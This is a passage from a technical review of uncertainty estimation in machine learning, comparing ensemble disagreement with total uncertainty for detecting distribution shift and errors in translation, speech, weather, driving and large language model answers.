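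Results differ by more than ten points between the two test sets, far more than between the ensemble and its members. Both the news and the Reddit comments changed between the sets, so it's unclear which change made the evaluation set easier.

### Translation quality

The ensemble also translates better than its members. Both BLEU and eGLEU, which measure overlap with the reference translation, are higher for the ensemble:

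| Test data | BLEU, single | BLEU, ensemble | eGLEU, single | eGLEU, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, news | 32.04 | 32.73 | 34.45 | 35.09 |
| Development, Reddit | 20.65 | 21.06 | 22.66 | 23.00 |
| Evaluation, news | 29.52 | 30.08 | 30.39 | 30.88 |
| Evaluation, Reddit | 21.00 | 21.54 | 23.19 | 23.60 |

The ensemble's improvement over single models is about as large for news as for Reddit. On the evaluation set, the BLEU gap between news and Reddit is 8.52 points for single models and 8.54 for the ensemble. On the development set, the gap is 11.39 for single models and 11.67 for the ensemble. The ensemble translates slightly better overall, but its advantage is no larger on Reddit's unusual language.

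The beams often contain better translations than the models' probabilities suggest. Picking the best of the ensemble's five hypotheses for every evaluation sentence would give an average GLEU of 33.31, compared with an eGLEU of 27.20.

### Retention curves

Besides telling Reddit from news, Malinin and colleagues want to use the score to find bad translations, so that a human can replace them. An error-retention curve simulates this. It starts at the average error of all the model's translations and shows how that average changes as they are replaced with reference translations one at a time, beginning with the most uncertain. The error of a translation is 100 minus its eGLEU, and a replaced translation has an error of zero. A smaller area under the curve (R-AUC) is better.

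For example, suppose four translations have errors of 80, 60, 40 and 20. If the uncertainty score ranks them perfectly, the average error falls from 50 to 30, 15, 5 and 0, and the area is 18.75. With a random order, the average error would fall in a straight line, for an expected area of 25. Now suppose a better translator makes every error a tenth smaller. The area also shrinks by a tenth, to 16.88, although the uncertainty score ranks the sentences as before.

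R-AUC therefore rewards better translations as well as better uncertainty estimates. Malinin and colleagues warn that translation quality can matter more than the ranking when most errors are of similar size. Their results allow a rough separation of the two effects, because the expected area under a random ranking is half the average error:

| System | Average error | Area with random ranking | Reported R-AUC | Reduction from ranking |
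|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, single | 70.33 | 35.17 | 33.22 | 1.95 |
| Development, ensemble | 69.81 | 34.91 | 32.87 | 2.04 |
| Evaluation, single | 73.24 | 36.62 | 34.80 | 1.82 |
| Evaluation, ensemble | 72.80 | 36.40 | 34.57 | 1.83 |

On the evaluation set, the ensemble's R-AUC is better by 0.23, and better translations account for 0.22 of this. On the development set, they account for 0.26 of the 0.35 improvement. So the ensemble's uncertainty score was hardly any better for finding bad translations, although it was slightly better for finding Reddit comments.

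Malinin and colleagues also use a second kind of curve, which is more sensitive to the ranking. A translation counts as acceptable if its error is below a fixed threshold, and F1 measures how well low uncertainty identifies the acceptable ones. F1 combines the share of translations accepted for low uncertainty that are acceptable with the share of acceptable translations that are accepted. The area under this curve rises from 0.43 to 0.44 on the development set and from 0.37 to 0.38 on the evaluation set. Better translations raise this area too, so these gains are ambiguous in the same way.

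The competition that accompanied the benchmark in 2021 ranked translation entries by R-AUC. Yandex Research also planned to compute each entry's ROC-AUC, which didn't affect the ranking. According to the results page of Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, the translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' benchmark.

This is weak evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty score is hard to improve, since an entry with a better score could still lose by translating worse. The field was also small. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* counts 50 participants in the first phase and 17 teams or individuals in the second, across translation, weather and driving combined.

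### What else the ensemble changes

The ensemble uses different probabilities from a single model. It also usually scores different hypotheses, because beam search follows the averaged probabilities. Either difference could affect the ROC-AUC.

Averaging can also help without measuring disagreement, because it cancels some of the random error in each member's score. Suppose one member gives two Reddit comments scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Both give two news sentences 0.6 and 0.3. Each member puts three of the four comment-news pairs in the right order, for a ROC-AUC of 75%. The averaged scores are 0.7 and 0.7 for the comments and 0.6 and 0.3 for the news, so the ROC-AUC rises to 100%. The average doesn't measure disagreement, since a sentence that both members score 0.7 would also average 0.7.

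Malinin and colleagues don't report the members' average entropy or their mutual information as a score for the translation task, so we can't attribute the gain to knowledge uncertainty.

A few comparisons would settle the question. Scoring one fixed set of hypotheses with a single member and then with the ensemble would show what the averaged probabilities contribute. The members' average entropy could then be compared with the ensemble's total entropy on the same hypotheses. If both detected Reddit comments equally well, disagreement between members would have added nothing to detection. Training one larger model that translates as well as the ensemble would help check whether the gain simply comes with better translation.

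*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for detectors with two possible answers, to test whether disagreement alone ranks errors better than total uncertainty, which includes disagreement.

### A later test on the same sentences

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, made the most important of these comparisons on the Shifts evaluation data. They used five copies of mBART, a model pretrained on many languages, and trained each for English-to-Russian translation with a different seed. All the scores below are length-normalised, and the ensemble averages its members' probabilities per token:

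| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single model, probability of the best hypothesis | 74% |
| Single model, probability averaged over the beam | 79% |
| Single model, token entropy | 74% |
| Ensemble, averaged NLL | 78% |
| Ensemble, total token entropy | 81% |
| Members' average token entropy | 81% |
| Mutual information | 70% |

Total entropy and the members' average entropy detected Reddit comments equally well, so adding disagreement made no visible difference. Disagreement alone did worse than any single-model score. The average entropy of five members, which includes no term for disagreement, reached 81%, compared with 74% for one model's entropy. Some of this gain may come from using the ensemble's hypotheses, but one would expect a gain if averaging cancels random errors.

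The ensemble didn't improve the averaged NLL, the measure closest to the Shifts score. The ensemble's averaged NLL reached 78%, while a single model's beam-averaged probability reached 79%. The two formulas differ slightly, so the one-point difference means little.

All five members started from the same pretrained model, so they may disagree less than three models trained from scratch. One sign of this is that mutual information, reverse mutual information and pairwise divergence have the same ROC-AUC, to the nearest point, in all eight translation comparisons. When members differ only slightly, these measures are nearly proportional and so rank sentences in nearly the same order. Total entropy is then also close to average entropy.

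One result doesn't fit this explanation. When Vazhentsev and colleagues weighted each member by the probability it assigned to the earlier tokens, as per-sentence averaging does, the ROC-AUC of total entropy dropped from 81% to 58%. If the members are nearly identical, changing their weights should barely affect the ROC-AUC. Even if one member got all the weight, the ROC-AUC should be close to the single-model 74%, so the weighted calculation may contain an error.

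Their own preferred methods measure how far the model's internal representation of a sentence is from those of the training sentences, and ignore the output probabilities. On the Shifts data, the best of these methods reached only 73%.

### Whether ensemble gains need disagreement

There is more evidence on this question for image classifiers. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images showed the same categories of object as the training images but came from new sources or had added effects such as blur and fog. Their main measure of disagreement was the variance of the members' probabilities. The ensemble's uncertainty is the sum of this variance and the members' average uncertainty.

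The members disagreed more on shifted images, as expected, but each member was also less certain about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images with the same average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement almost vanished. The remaining difference was either a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

If the pattern held exactly, a Reddit comment and a news sentence with the same average uncertainty would tend to have the same amount of disagreement. Disagreement would then give no information about a sentence's source beyond what the average uncertainty provides, so total uncertainty couldn't beat the best detector based on average uncertainty alone. The equal results of 81% in the mBART test are consistent with this.

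Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of about equal accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. More generally, performance on ordinary images predicted performance on shifted ones in the same way for ensembles as for single models. The Shifts translations seem to follow a similar pattern, since the ensemble improved results on news and Reddit by about the same amount.

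Their findings concern ensembles of neural networks, not disagreement in general. They show that exact Bayesian inference does produce more disagreement on shifted data, even at the same noise level. Young gives a theoretical reason why ensembles may not do the same. If training completely determines the members' predictions, their disagreement shrinks to zero, even where the data don't determine the right answer. Otherwise, the disagreement comes from the random starting parameters, and its size depends on a training setting rather than on what the data leave unknown.

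*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends a Bayesian interpretation of ensembles, arguing that they average exactly over a posterior if the prior is learned from the data. That argument may justify averaging the members' predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the members will disagree more about unfamiliar inputs.

Later experiments have given mixed results on how useful disagreement between ensemble members is. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ImageNet classifiers and found that mutual information, which measures this disagreement, had a 30–40% worse false-positive rate than a single model's entropy on some shifted sets. They attribute the success of ensembles instead to combining members that each detect unfamiliar images imperfectly but do so better together. In their tests, averaging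 the members' separate detection scores worked even better than the usual ensemble scores.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) used ensembles to predict El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, in simulations of a changing climate. Here, however, disagreement reliably indicated that errors were growing as conditions shifted, as its defenders expect, while the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable.

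Disagreement can carry useful information about shift, depending on the task. For translation into Russian, the mBART results suggest that better individual scores explain most or all of an ensemble's advantage. They don't rule out a small contribution from disagreement among the three Shifts models, which were trained from scratch.

### Sentence length

The Reddit comments in the evaluation set average 16.1 English words, compared with 25.1 for the news. The Russian references average 16.4 and 24.1 words. This difference in length affects any score that sums token NLLs. If the models' translations are about as long as the references, the NLL per word must be 47% higher for Reddit to make the average totals equal. A summed NLL would therefore tend to wrongly rank news as more uncertain.

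Malinin and Gales avoid this by dividing by length, and the results suggest that the Shifts score does too. Its ROC-AUC of 79–80% is close to the 78–79% that Vazhentsev and colleagues got from similar length-normalised scores on the same sentences. They used different models, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the Shifts score is length-normalised.

Dividing by length doesn't remove every effect of length. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so short sentences get more extreme scores in both directions, and the end marker has more weight in them. A detector that ignored the models and flagged the shortest sentences would also find many Reddit comments, so its ROC-AUC would be a useful baseline. Comparing only news and Reddit sentences of the same length would be better still, and the anomaly labels could then be used to check whether slang, spelling or emojis raise the score.

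## When total uncertainty detects shift and when it fails

In the mBART test on the Shifts data, Reddit comments tended to have both higher average entropy and more disagreement between members than news did. Other kinds of shift can move these two quantities in opposite directions. Total uncertainty then falls on shifted inputs if data uncertainty drops by more than knowledge uncertainty rises. These invented values show such a case:

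| Input | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Shifted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A detector that uses total uncertainty would rate the shifted input as more familiar, although the ensemble members disagree about it six times as much. A detector that uses only knowledge uncertainty would rank the two inputs correctly.

Data uncertainty can also hide a shift when its average stays the same, if it varies enough between sentences. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.5 for both shifted and in-domain sentences. Knowledge uncertainty again rises from 0.05 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the two are independent and normally distributed, knowledge uncertainty separates the two groups of sentences almost perfectly, while total uncertainty has a ROC-AUC of only 64%.

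### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Malinin and Gales trained ten Transformer-Big models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and used 3,003 English news sentences as in-domain data. They compared these with four kinds of unfamiliar input: transcripts of people reading books aloud, which they treat as spoken English, news sentences with the words shuffled, and news sentences in French and in German. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the ensemble's averaged NLL (total uncertainty) and of reverse mutual information (RMI), which measures how far the members are from the ensemble's prediction:

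| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken English | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| Shuffled words | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| French | 21.7% | 79.6% |
| German | 34.9% | 89.2% |

Both scores use all five hypotheses in the beam and divide by length. The weights use a temperature of 10, so a hypothesis with probability 0.86 gets only 1.6 times the weight of one with probability 0.01. This total uncertainty is therefore close to the plain average that Malinin and colleagues describe for the Shifts translation test.

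Total uncertainty and RMI detect spoken English about equally well. Total uncertainty rises when words are shuffled, but RMI separates shuffled sentences from normal ones much better. On French and German, total uncertainty does worse than chance. A random French sentence has lower total uncertainty than a random English one 78% of the time.

Reversing the score would raise the result for French from 21.7% to 78.3% but lower the result for shuffled words from 82.7% to 17.3%. The operator of a translation service could choose the right direction only by knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

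### Confident copying

Malinin and Gales found that when the input was French or German, the ensemble copied the words with high confidence instead of translating them. Translation models can learn this habit from untranslated sentences in their training data. A sentence has many possible translations but only one exact copy, so once a model starts copying, it has little uncertainty about what comes next.

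The members can still disagree about how likely the copy is. For a word in an ordinary English sentence, two members might give the chosen translation probabilities of 0.71 and 0.69. The ensemble's NLL is 0.357, and the members' mean NLL exceeds it by only 0.0001. For a copied French word, they might give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80. The ensemble's NLL falls to 0.111, but the members' mean NLL exceeds it by 0.006. This difference is the word's contribution to RMI, so RMI rises while total uncertainty falls.

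Using the whole beam also helps. RMI reached 79.6% on French and 89.2% on German with the whole beam, but only 70.9% and 76.0% with the best hypothesis alone. The other hypotheses probably depart from the exact copy at some point, and the ensemble members may disagree more about those departures.

Removing length normalisation improved detection of French input from 21.7% to 50.9% with total uncertainty and from 79.6% to 87.7% with RMI. Malinin and Gales suggest that a longer output has more chances to contain a word that the models fail to copy, and that dividing by length hides the resulting disagreement. But length itself may explain much of the change. The French sentences average 32.1 words, while the reference translations of the in-domain sentences average 28.2, so copies of French are longer than ordinary outputs and get higher summed scores. German input doesn't have this length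 advantage, and its results changed little. For spoken English and shuffled words, both measures did worse without normalisation.

To study copying directly, Malinin and Gales also fed the models fixed outputs and scored those, instead of letting the models write their own. The in-domain pairs were English sentences with German translations, and the other pairs changed one or both languages:

| Source and output | Total uncertainty | Sentence-level RMI | Token-level RMI |
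|---|---|---|---|
| German source, English output | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| English source, English copy | 58.3% | 76.6% | 82.7% |
| German source, German copy | 11.3% | 41.0% | 67.1% |

Sentence-level RMI uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the output, while token-level RMI compares the members' full distributions at each step. All scores detect a German source almost perfectly when the model does not copy it, so the failure comes from copying rather than from the foreign language.

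Malinin and Gales conclude that total uncertainty fails on forced copies and knowledge uncertainty does not, but sentence-level RMI, a measure of knowledge uncertainty, does worse than chance on German copies. They also write that copying is more harmful with sentences in the source language, but in their results it is more harmful with German sentences. These models learned to write German, so they may assign high probability to a German copy both because it is a copy and because it is fluent text.

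This problem is probably smaller in the Shifts translation test. Malinin and colleagues removed training pairs with identical source and target sentences, which eliminates exact copies but not partial ones. English and Russian also use different alphabets, so a copied English sentence looks unlike nearly all the text the models were trained to produce.

### Comparing the translations themselves

Disagreement between translations can also be measured without probabilities. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) did this for a German-to-English model that they tested on Dutch, which shares many words with German. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get several different translations from one trained model. They then compared the translations in pairs, measuring each pair's disagreement as the squared difference between its BLEU overlap score and a perfect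 score.

This measure, called BLEU variance, clearly separated Dutch from German. The shortest outputs for Dutch input averaged about 4,770, while even the longest outputs for German input averaged only about 2,790. Two scores based on probabilities worked less well. One was the logarithm of a translation's probability averaged over the dropout runs, which is close to an ensemble's NLL for a single hypothesis.

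The model had responded to Dutch with different nonsense on each run, often repeating the same fragment of a word many times. Copying has the opposite effect, because identical copies overlap perfectly and so have no BLEU variance. Malinin and Gales tried BLEU variance on their ten English-German models, and it reached 80.8% on shuffled words but only 46.8% on French and 36.1% on German. RMI can detect differences in the members' confidence even when they all write the same words.

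BLEU variance also requires a separate beam search for each member, which RMI does not.

### Why speech recognition is easier

Malinin and Gales ran similar tests with six speech recognition models trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Here total uncertainty worked about as well as RMI:

| Unfamiliar recordings | Total uncertainty | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| Harder audiobook recordings | 76.3% | 76.1% |
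| Meetings | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| French speech | 99.7% | 99.8% |

They give several reasons for the difference. A recording contains information about the speaker, the background noise and the equipment, while a translation model receives only words. A recording also normally has one correct transcription, so data uncertainty is low and the models are usually confident on familiar speech, but their predictions spread out when the recording doesn't match the training data. A speech model also can't copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text.

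If data uncertainty is already low on familiar inputs, it has little room to fall on unfamiliar ones. The speech ensemble's reference NLL was 0.20 per token on clean audiobooks, compared with 1.33 for the English-German ensemble on news. This comparison is only rough, because the two tasks use different vocabularies and the reference NLL includes the models' errors. Still, the speech ensemble has little room to become more confident, while the translation ensemble has much more.

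### Weather forecasts

The weather part of Shifts shows a large gap between the two kinds of score without any copying. Malinin and colleagues trained ten models, each built from many small decision trees, to predict precipitation type. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September and early April, and the shifted evaluation data from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 68.2% on in-domain data to 46.7% on shifted data.

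| Purpose of the score | Entropy (total uncertainty) | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting shift (ROC-AUC) | 66.76% | 83.68% |
| Detecting errors (F1-AUC) | 57.89% | 56.93% |

RMI was much better at detecting shift, but entropy was slightly better at finding wrong predictions. At the ensemble's overall accuracy of 57.3%, the F1-AUC (the area under the F1 curve described for the translation test) would be about 48% for a random ranking and about 71% for a perfect one. Entropy's score is about 41% of the way from random to perfect, and RMI's is about 37%. For these forecasts, someone who wanted a single score for both purposes could use RMI and be only slightly worse at finding wrong predictions.

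Results for predicting temperature were similar. Total variance detected shift with a ROC-AUC of 65.99%, compared with 79.90% for the members' pairwise divergence, but total variance was better at detecting errors.

The size of the gap also depends on the type of model. When Malinin and colleagues replaced the decision trees with an ensemble of neural networks, entropy improved to 70.37% and RMI fell to 76.36% for precipitation. RMI's advantage shrank from 17 points to 6, although the data and the shift were the same.

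### Driving predictions

In the third part of Shifts, models predict where vehicles will be over the next five seconds. They train on scenes in Moscow without rain or snow, and the shifted evaluation scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. None of the uncertainty scores separated the shifted scenes from the familiar ones, with ROC-AUC between 46.7% and 54.5% (chance is 50%) across every version Malinin and colleagues tried.

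These scores differ from the one in the translation test. Each member proposes ten paths for a vehicle, and every member then computes a log-probability for every path. The main version averages each path's log-probabilities over the members, and the uncertainty score is minus the mean of the five highest averages.

The program averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities, so it computes the members' mean NLL on the ensemble's outputs. If those outputs were sampled at random from the ensemble, this would equal total uncertainty plus RMI on average. The program keeps only the five most probable paths, which makes the result an even less direct measure of total uncertainty. The driving results therefore don't directly test total uncertainty, and Malinin and colleagues don't report a separate measure of disagreement for this task.

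They did try lowering a path's score when the members disagree about it, by subtracting the standard deviation of their log-probabilities from the mean, but this version also stayed near chance. They suggest that high data uncertainty in all scenes may explain this. A car at a junction may turn left or right in any city, and this ambiguity could easily hide a small effect of the unfamiliar location.

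The same scores were very good at finding bad predictions. For the better of the two model types, an ensemble of five had an average error of 65.20 on the evaluation data, so replacing its predictions in random order would give an expected area of 32.60 under the error-retention curve. Replacing them in order of their scores gave an area of 10.57. A score can therefore help identify predictions to distrust even if it cannot detect shift.

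### Why errors call for a different score

Malinin and Gales also found that total uncertainty was better than RMI for finding errors. They summarised error-retention curves with a measure for which 100% means that the ranking is as good as possible and 0% means that it is no better than random:

| Task | Total uncertainty | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| English-German translation | 45.8% | 28.9% |
| English-French translation | 39.0% | 32.4% |
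| Speech, clean audiobooks | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Speech, harder audiobooks | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| Speech, meetings | 66.8% | 63.5% |

An error can come from either kind of uncertainty. If half of the people who say "I was tired" are women, an ensemble that always picks one gender will be wrong half the time, even if its members agree perfectly. Disagreement is then zero, so it can't flag these errors, but total uncertainty is 0.693. Total uncertainty is also 0.693 for "no cap" when the members are split, and the ensemble again has an even chance of being wrong. Giving both sentences the same score is a drawback for detecting unfamiliar slang, but it is correct for predicting errors.

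Malinin and Gales measured translation quality with BLEU, which may exaggerate this advantage. They point out that a good translation gets a low BLEU score if it shares few words with the reference. This should happen more often when a sentence has many good translations, which is also when data uncertainty is high. BLEU can't be the whole explanation, though, because total uncertainty also did better in speech recognition, where there is usually only one correct transcript.

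Detecting errors and detecting shift also require different ways of computing the score. The probabilities of a translation's own tokens are more useful for judging it than those of words the model didn't choose. For English-German, the NLL of the best hypothesis reached 45.8%, while the token entropies along it reached only 28.1%. Adding the other hypotheses in the beam either made little difference or made error detection worse, and raising the temperature made it much worse. Both changes helped detect shift in translation.

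In the Shifts translation test, Malinin and colleagues used one average over five hypotheses for both purposes, and that average was probably not ideal for both. The mismatch may be small because their measure of translation quality also averages over all five hypotheses.

Disagreement between translations can reveal errors better than probability scores when a model has seen too little relevant data. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on only 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary and tested it on news and on speeches from the European Parliament. BLEU variance was much better than the probability scores at finding bad translations on both test sets. With 4.6 million training pairs and familiar test data, the three scores did about equally well. Part of the difference may come from the translations themselves, since the BLEU variance method also selects the translation that agrees best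 with the others.

### Errors that the members share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all members make with equal confidence. The clearest example in Malinin and Gales is an ensemble of ten English-French models. On French input, RMI scored 94.8%, while total uncertainty scored 42.1%, which is worse than chance. On German, which was in neither half of the training data, total uncertainty fell to 14.5% and RMI to 67.8%. With only the best hypothesis, RMI scored 39.2% on German. Malinin and Gales suggest that the models copy an unfamiliar language so strongly that even the measures of knowledge uncertainty work less well.

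*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the loss that comes from missing knowledge into two components, according to whether an ensemble can access them. One way to make such a separation exact is to use a geometric average G, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each output, takes the M-th root, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If P is the true distribution, then

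(1/M) Σₘ KL(P‖Pₘ) = KL(P‖G) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(G‖Pₘ)

The left side is the members' average error. The last term is their disagreement, which a program can compute without knowing the correct answer. KL(P‖G) is the error that remains after averaging the members' predictions, and computing it requires the correct answer.

Suppose that everyone who knows the slang translates "no cap" in the same way, and that two ensemble members give this translation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average error is 1.204, which splits into 0.511 of disagreement and 0.693 of remaining error. If both members instead give it a probability of 0.1, their average error rises to 2.303, but their disagreement falls to zero. Total uncertainty also falls, from 0.693 to 0.325, so neither measure shows that the ensemble is now further from the truth.

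How much an ensemble misses depends partly on what its members have in common. The experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* are somewhat reassuring. Most of the measured epistemic uncertainty seems to come from randomness in training, which an ensemble captures, and less from the random choice of training examples. But this comparison doesn't cover gaps that affect the whole source of data. For example, a different random sample of parliamentary debates would still contain very little slang.

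Members from a single training run should share even more errors. Malinin and Gales tested this with ten versions of one English-German model, saved near the end of its training. On spoken English, RMI was 75.0%, the same as for ten separately trained models, and on shuffled words it was only 1.8 points lower. The largest losses were on French (73.2% instead of 79.6%) and German (82.3% instead of 89.2%), where the models copy. Saved versions take much less compute than separate training runs, so they may still be worth using.

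According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as a model sees more in-domain data. The added data narrow the range of plausible parameters, so the plausible models increasingly agree, even about inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The translation results support this only in part. The English-French models had about nine times as much training data as the English-German ones, and their RMI was better on spoken English (83.6% against 75.0%) and shuffled words (98.7% against 96.5%). It was worse only on a language absent from the training data, where the English-French models scored 67.8% on German and the English-German models scored 79.6% on French. The language pairs differ too, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

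### Recent tests

Recent experiments on images mostly agree that disagreement is useful for detecting shift, but few of them compare it directly with total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information was the best measure of epistemic uncertainty for recognising unfamiliar images, using models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of food photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same for CIFAR-10. Both comparisons were between measures of epistemic uncertainty, so they don't show that any of these measures beats total uncertainty. The second paper also recommends deciding which predictions to reject with a measure that matches the type of error the user cares about, which supports using different scores for errors and shift.

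*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares the entropy of the ensemble's prediction with mutual information. It uses a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the different categories of CIFAR-10. Average entropy was 3.0 times as high on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones, and average mutual information was 3.4 times as high. The paper concludes that mutual information is the more informative score for detecting unfamiliar images. Its advantage seems modest compared with the one in the weather test, although a ratio of averages doesn't determine how well a score separates individual images.

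Total uncertainty, however, was usually better than disagreement at recognising unfamiliar image datasets in the 2024 tests by Schweighofer and colleagues, and at recognising Reddit comments in the mBART test.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* warns that a ROC-AUC depends on the kind of shift as well as the quality of the score. Therefore, if a translation service has tested total uncertainty only on Reddit comments, it can't assume that the score will also flag a sentence in the wrong language.

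## Applying the score to large language models

A large language model writes an answer one token at a time, as a translation model does, so its answers also have NLLs. Training several large models just to measure their disagreement usually costs too much, so the score nearly always comes from one model. Researchers mostly use it to find wrong answers, and much less often to find unfamiliar inputs.

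### Averaging over sampled answers

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) draws ten random answers to each question and takes the plain average of their NLLs. This is the sampling estimator from the translation case, so it converges to the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, which the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes the entropy of a prediction as total uncertainty, but also estimates it with samples from one model.

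The same calculation on the same kind of model is therefore called both "data uncertainty" and "total uncertainty", names that the Shifts benchmark reserves for different cases. "Total" seems the worse name here because a single model's score has no term for disagreement between models. Aichberger and colleagues define the total as the average NLL that other plausible models would give to this model's answers. It equals the model's entropy plus its average divergence from those other models. They estimate only the entropy, because calculating the divergence would require the other models.

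The decoding temperature affects the value to which the average converges. At each step, the program raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them, so a temperature τ below 1 favours the more likely tokens. This temperature changes which answers the program draws, whereas the one in the beam formula changed only the weights in the average. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.325. At τ = 0.5, the program draws the first answer 98.8% of the time. The average converges to 0.132 if the program scores the draws with the original probabilities, and to 0.066 if it uses the rescaled ones.

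Weighting each draw by the ratio of its original probability to its sharpened probability corrects the first of these averages. The rare answer gets a weight of 8.2, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that answer is drawn. Aichberger and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples needed that grows with the square of the largest weight.

Instruction tuning weakens the case for reading the score as an estimate of data uncertainty. A base model learns only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how text continues. Instruction tuning trains the model further to follow instructions by rewarding good responses, so the resulting probabilities need not match how often people give each answer. Cao and colleagues found that such training lowers entropy. But it doesn't necessarily make the score worse at finding errors. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the averaged NLL had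 a mean ROC-AUC (here, the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one) of 68.2% for three base models and 67.3% for their tuned versions.

Longer answers made much more difference. The averaged NLL reached 69% when the models answered in short phrases but only 56% when they answered in full sentences, with another language model judging correctness in both cases. Most tokens in a full sentence reflect choices of wording, and their NLLs can outweigh those of the few tokens that state the fact.

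Dividing the NLL by output length doesn't reliably remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) measures how scores vary with output length when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, translates, summarises and solves maths problems. Perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) and average token entropy both fell as outputs got longer. Measured translation quality hardly depended on length, so the lower scores of long translations did not mean they were better.

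### Wordings and meanings

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", each with a probability of 0.25. Every answer has an NLL of 1.386, so the averaged NLL is 1.386 too. But all four answers mean the same thing, so the model assigns all its probability to one meaning, and the entropy over meanings is zero.

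Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which both wording and meaning vary. "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over wordings and 0.33 over meanings. By the chain rule for entropy, the difference is the uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed, which is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618, or about two thirds of the entropy over wordings.

They call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy and estimate it in three steps:

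1. Draw several answers from the model. They found that fewer than twenty are often enough.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model checks whether each of two answers, read together with the question, implies the other. If both implications hold, the answers go into the same group. On 300 hand-labelled answers, this check was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.
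3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

The weights matter in the third step. Kuhn and colleagues print a formula that averages the groups' NLLs and counts each group once. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.204, whereas weighting each group by its probability gives 0.325. The plain average over a beam has the same distortion. They call the estimator unbiased, but it would be unbiased only with one term per sampled answer, so that likelier meanings count more often. Aichberger and colleagues write it in this form. They also test a discrete version from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), which ignores the model's probabilities and uses only the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the discrete version gives 0.325.

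*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) calls semantic entropy "aleatoric semantic uncertainty". People word the same answer differently, and if the task is to predict their words, this variation is data uncertainty. Semantic entropy treats the meaning as the outcome, so it is not a better estimate of that same data uncertainty. In translation, it would count an active and a passive version of a sentence as one outcome but *ustal* and *ustala* as two, because they indicate different genders for the speaker.

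### Scoring only the most likely answer

Aichberger and colleagues propose a simpler score, the NLL of the model's most likely answer. They derive it by replacing the logarithmic penalty used in entropy with a penalty of zero if the outcome is the most likely answer and one otherwise. The expected penalty is then one minus the probability of the most likely answer, which ranks questions in the same order as that answer's NLL. This NLL is never higher than the entropy.

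Finding the most likely answer exactly is too slow, so G-NLL, where G stands for greedy, scores the answer built by picking the likeliest token at each step. Greedy search can miss the best output, as it did in the toy model with "yes" and "ok". But in simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs of four tokens, small enough to check every output, greedy search usually came close to the right value, whereas entropy estimates from a few samples varied widely.

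They tested six language models on trivia, elementary maths problems and questions people had typed into Google:

| Score | Answers needed | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | 72.1% |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 70.7% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 70.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 69.0% |
| Averaged NLL, length-normalised | 10 | 68.9% |
| Averaged NLL | 10 | 67.7% |

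This agrees with Malinin and Gales's English-German translation results, where the NLL of the best hypothesis predicted errors well and adding the rest of the beam didn't help much.

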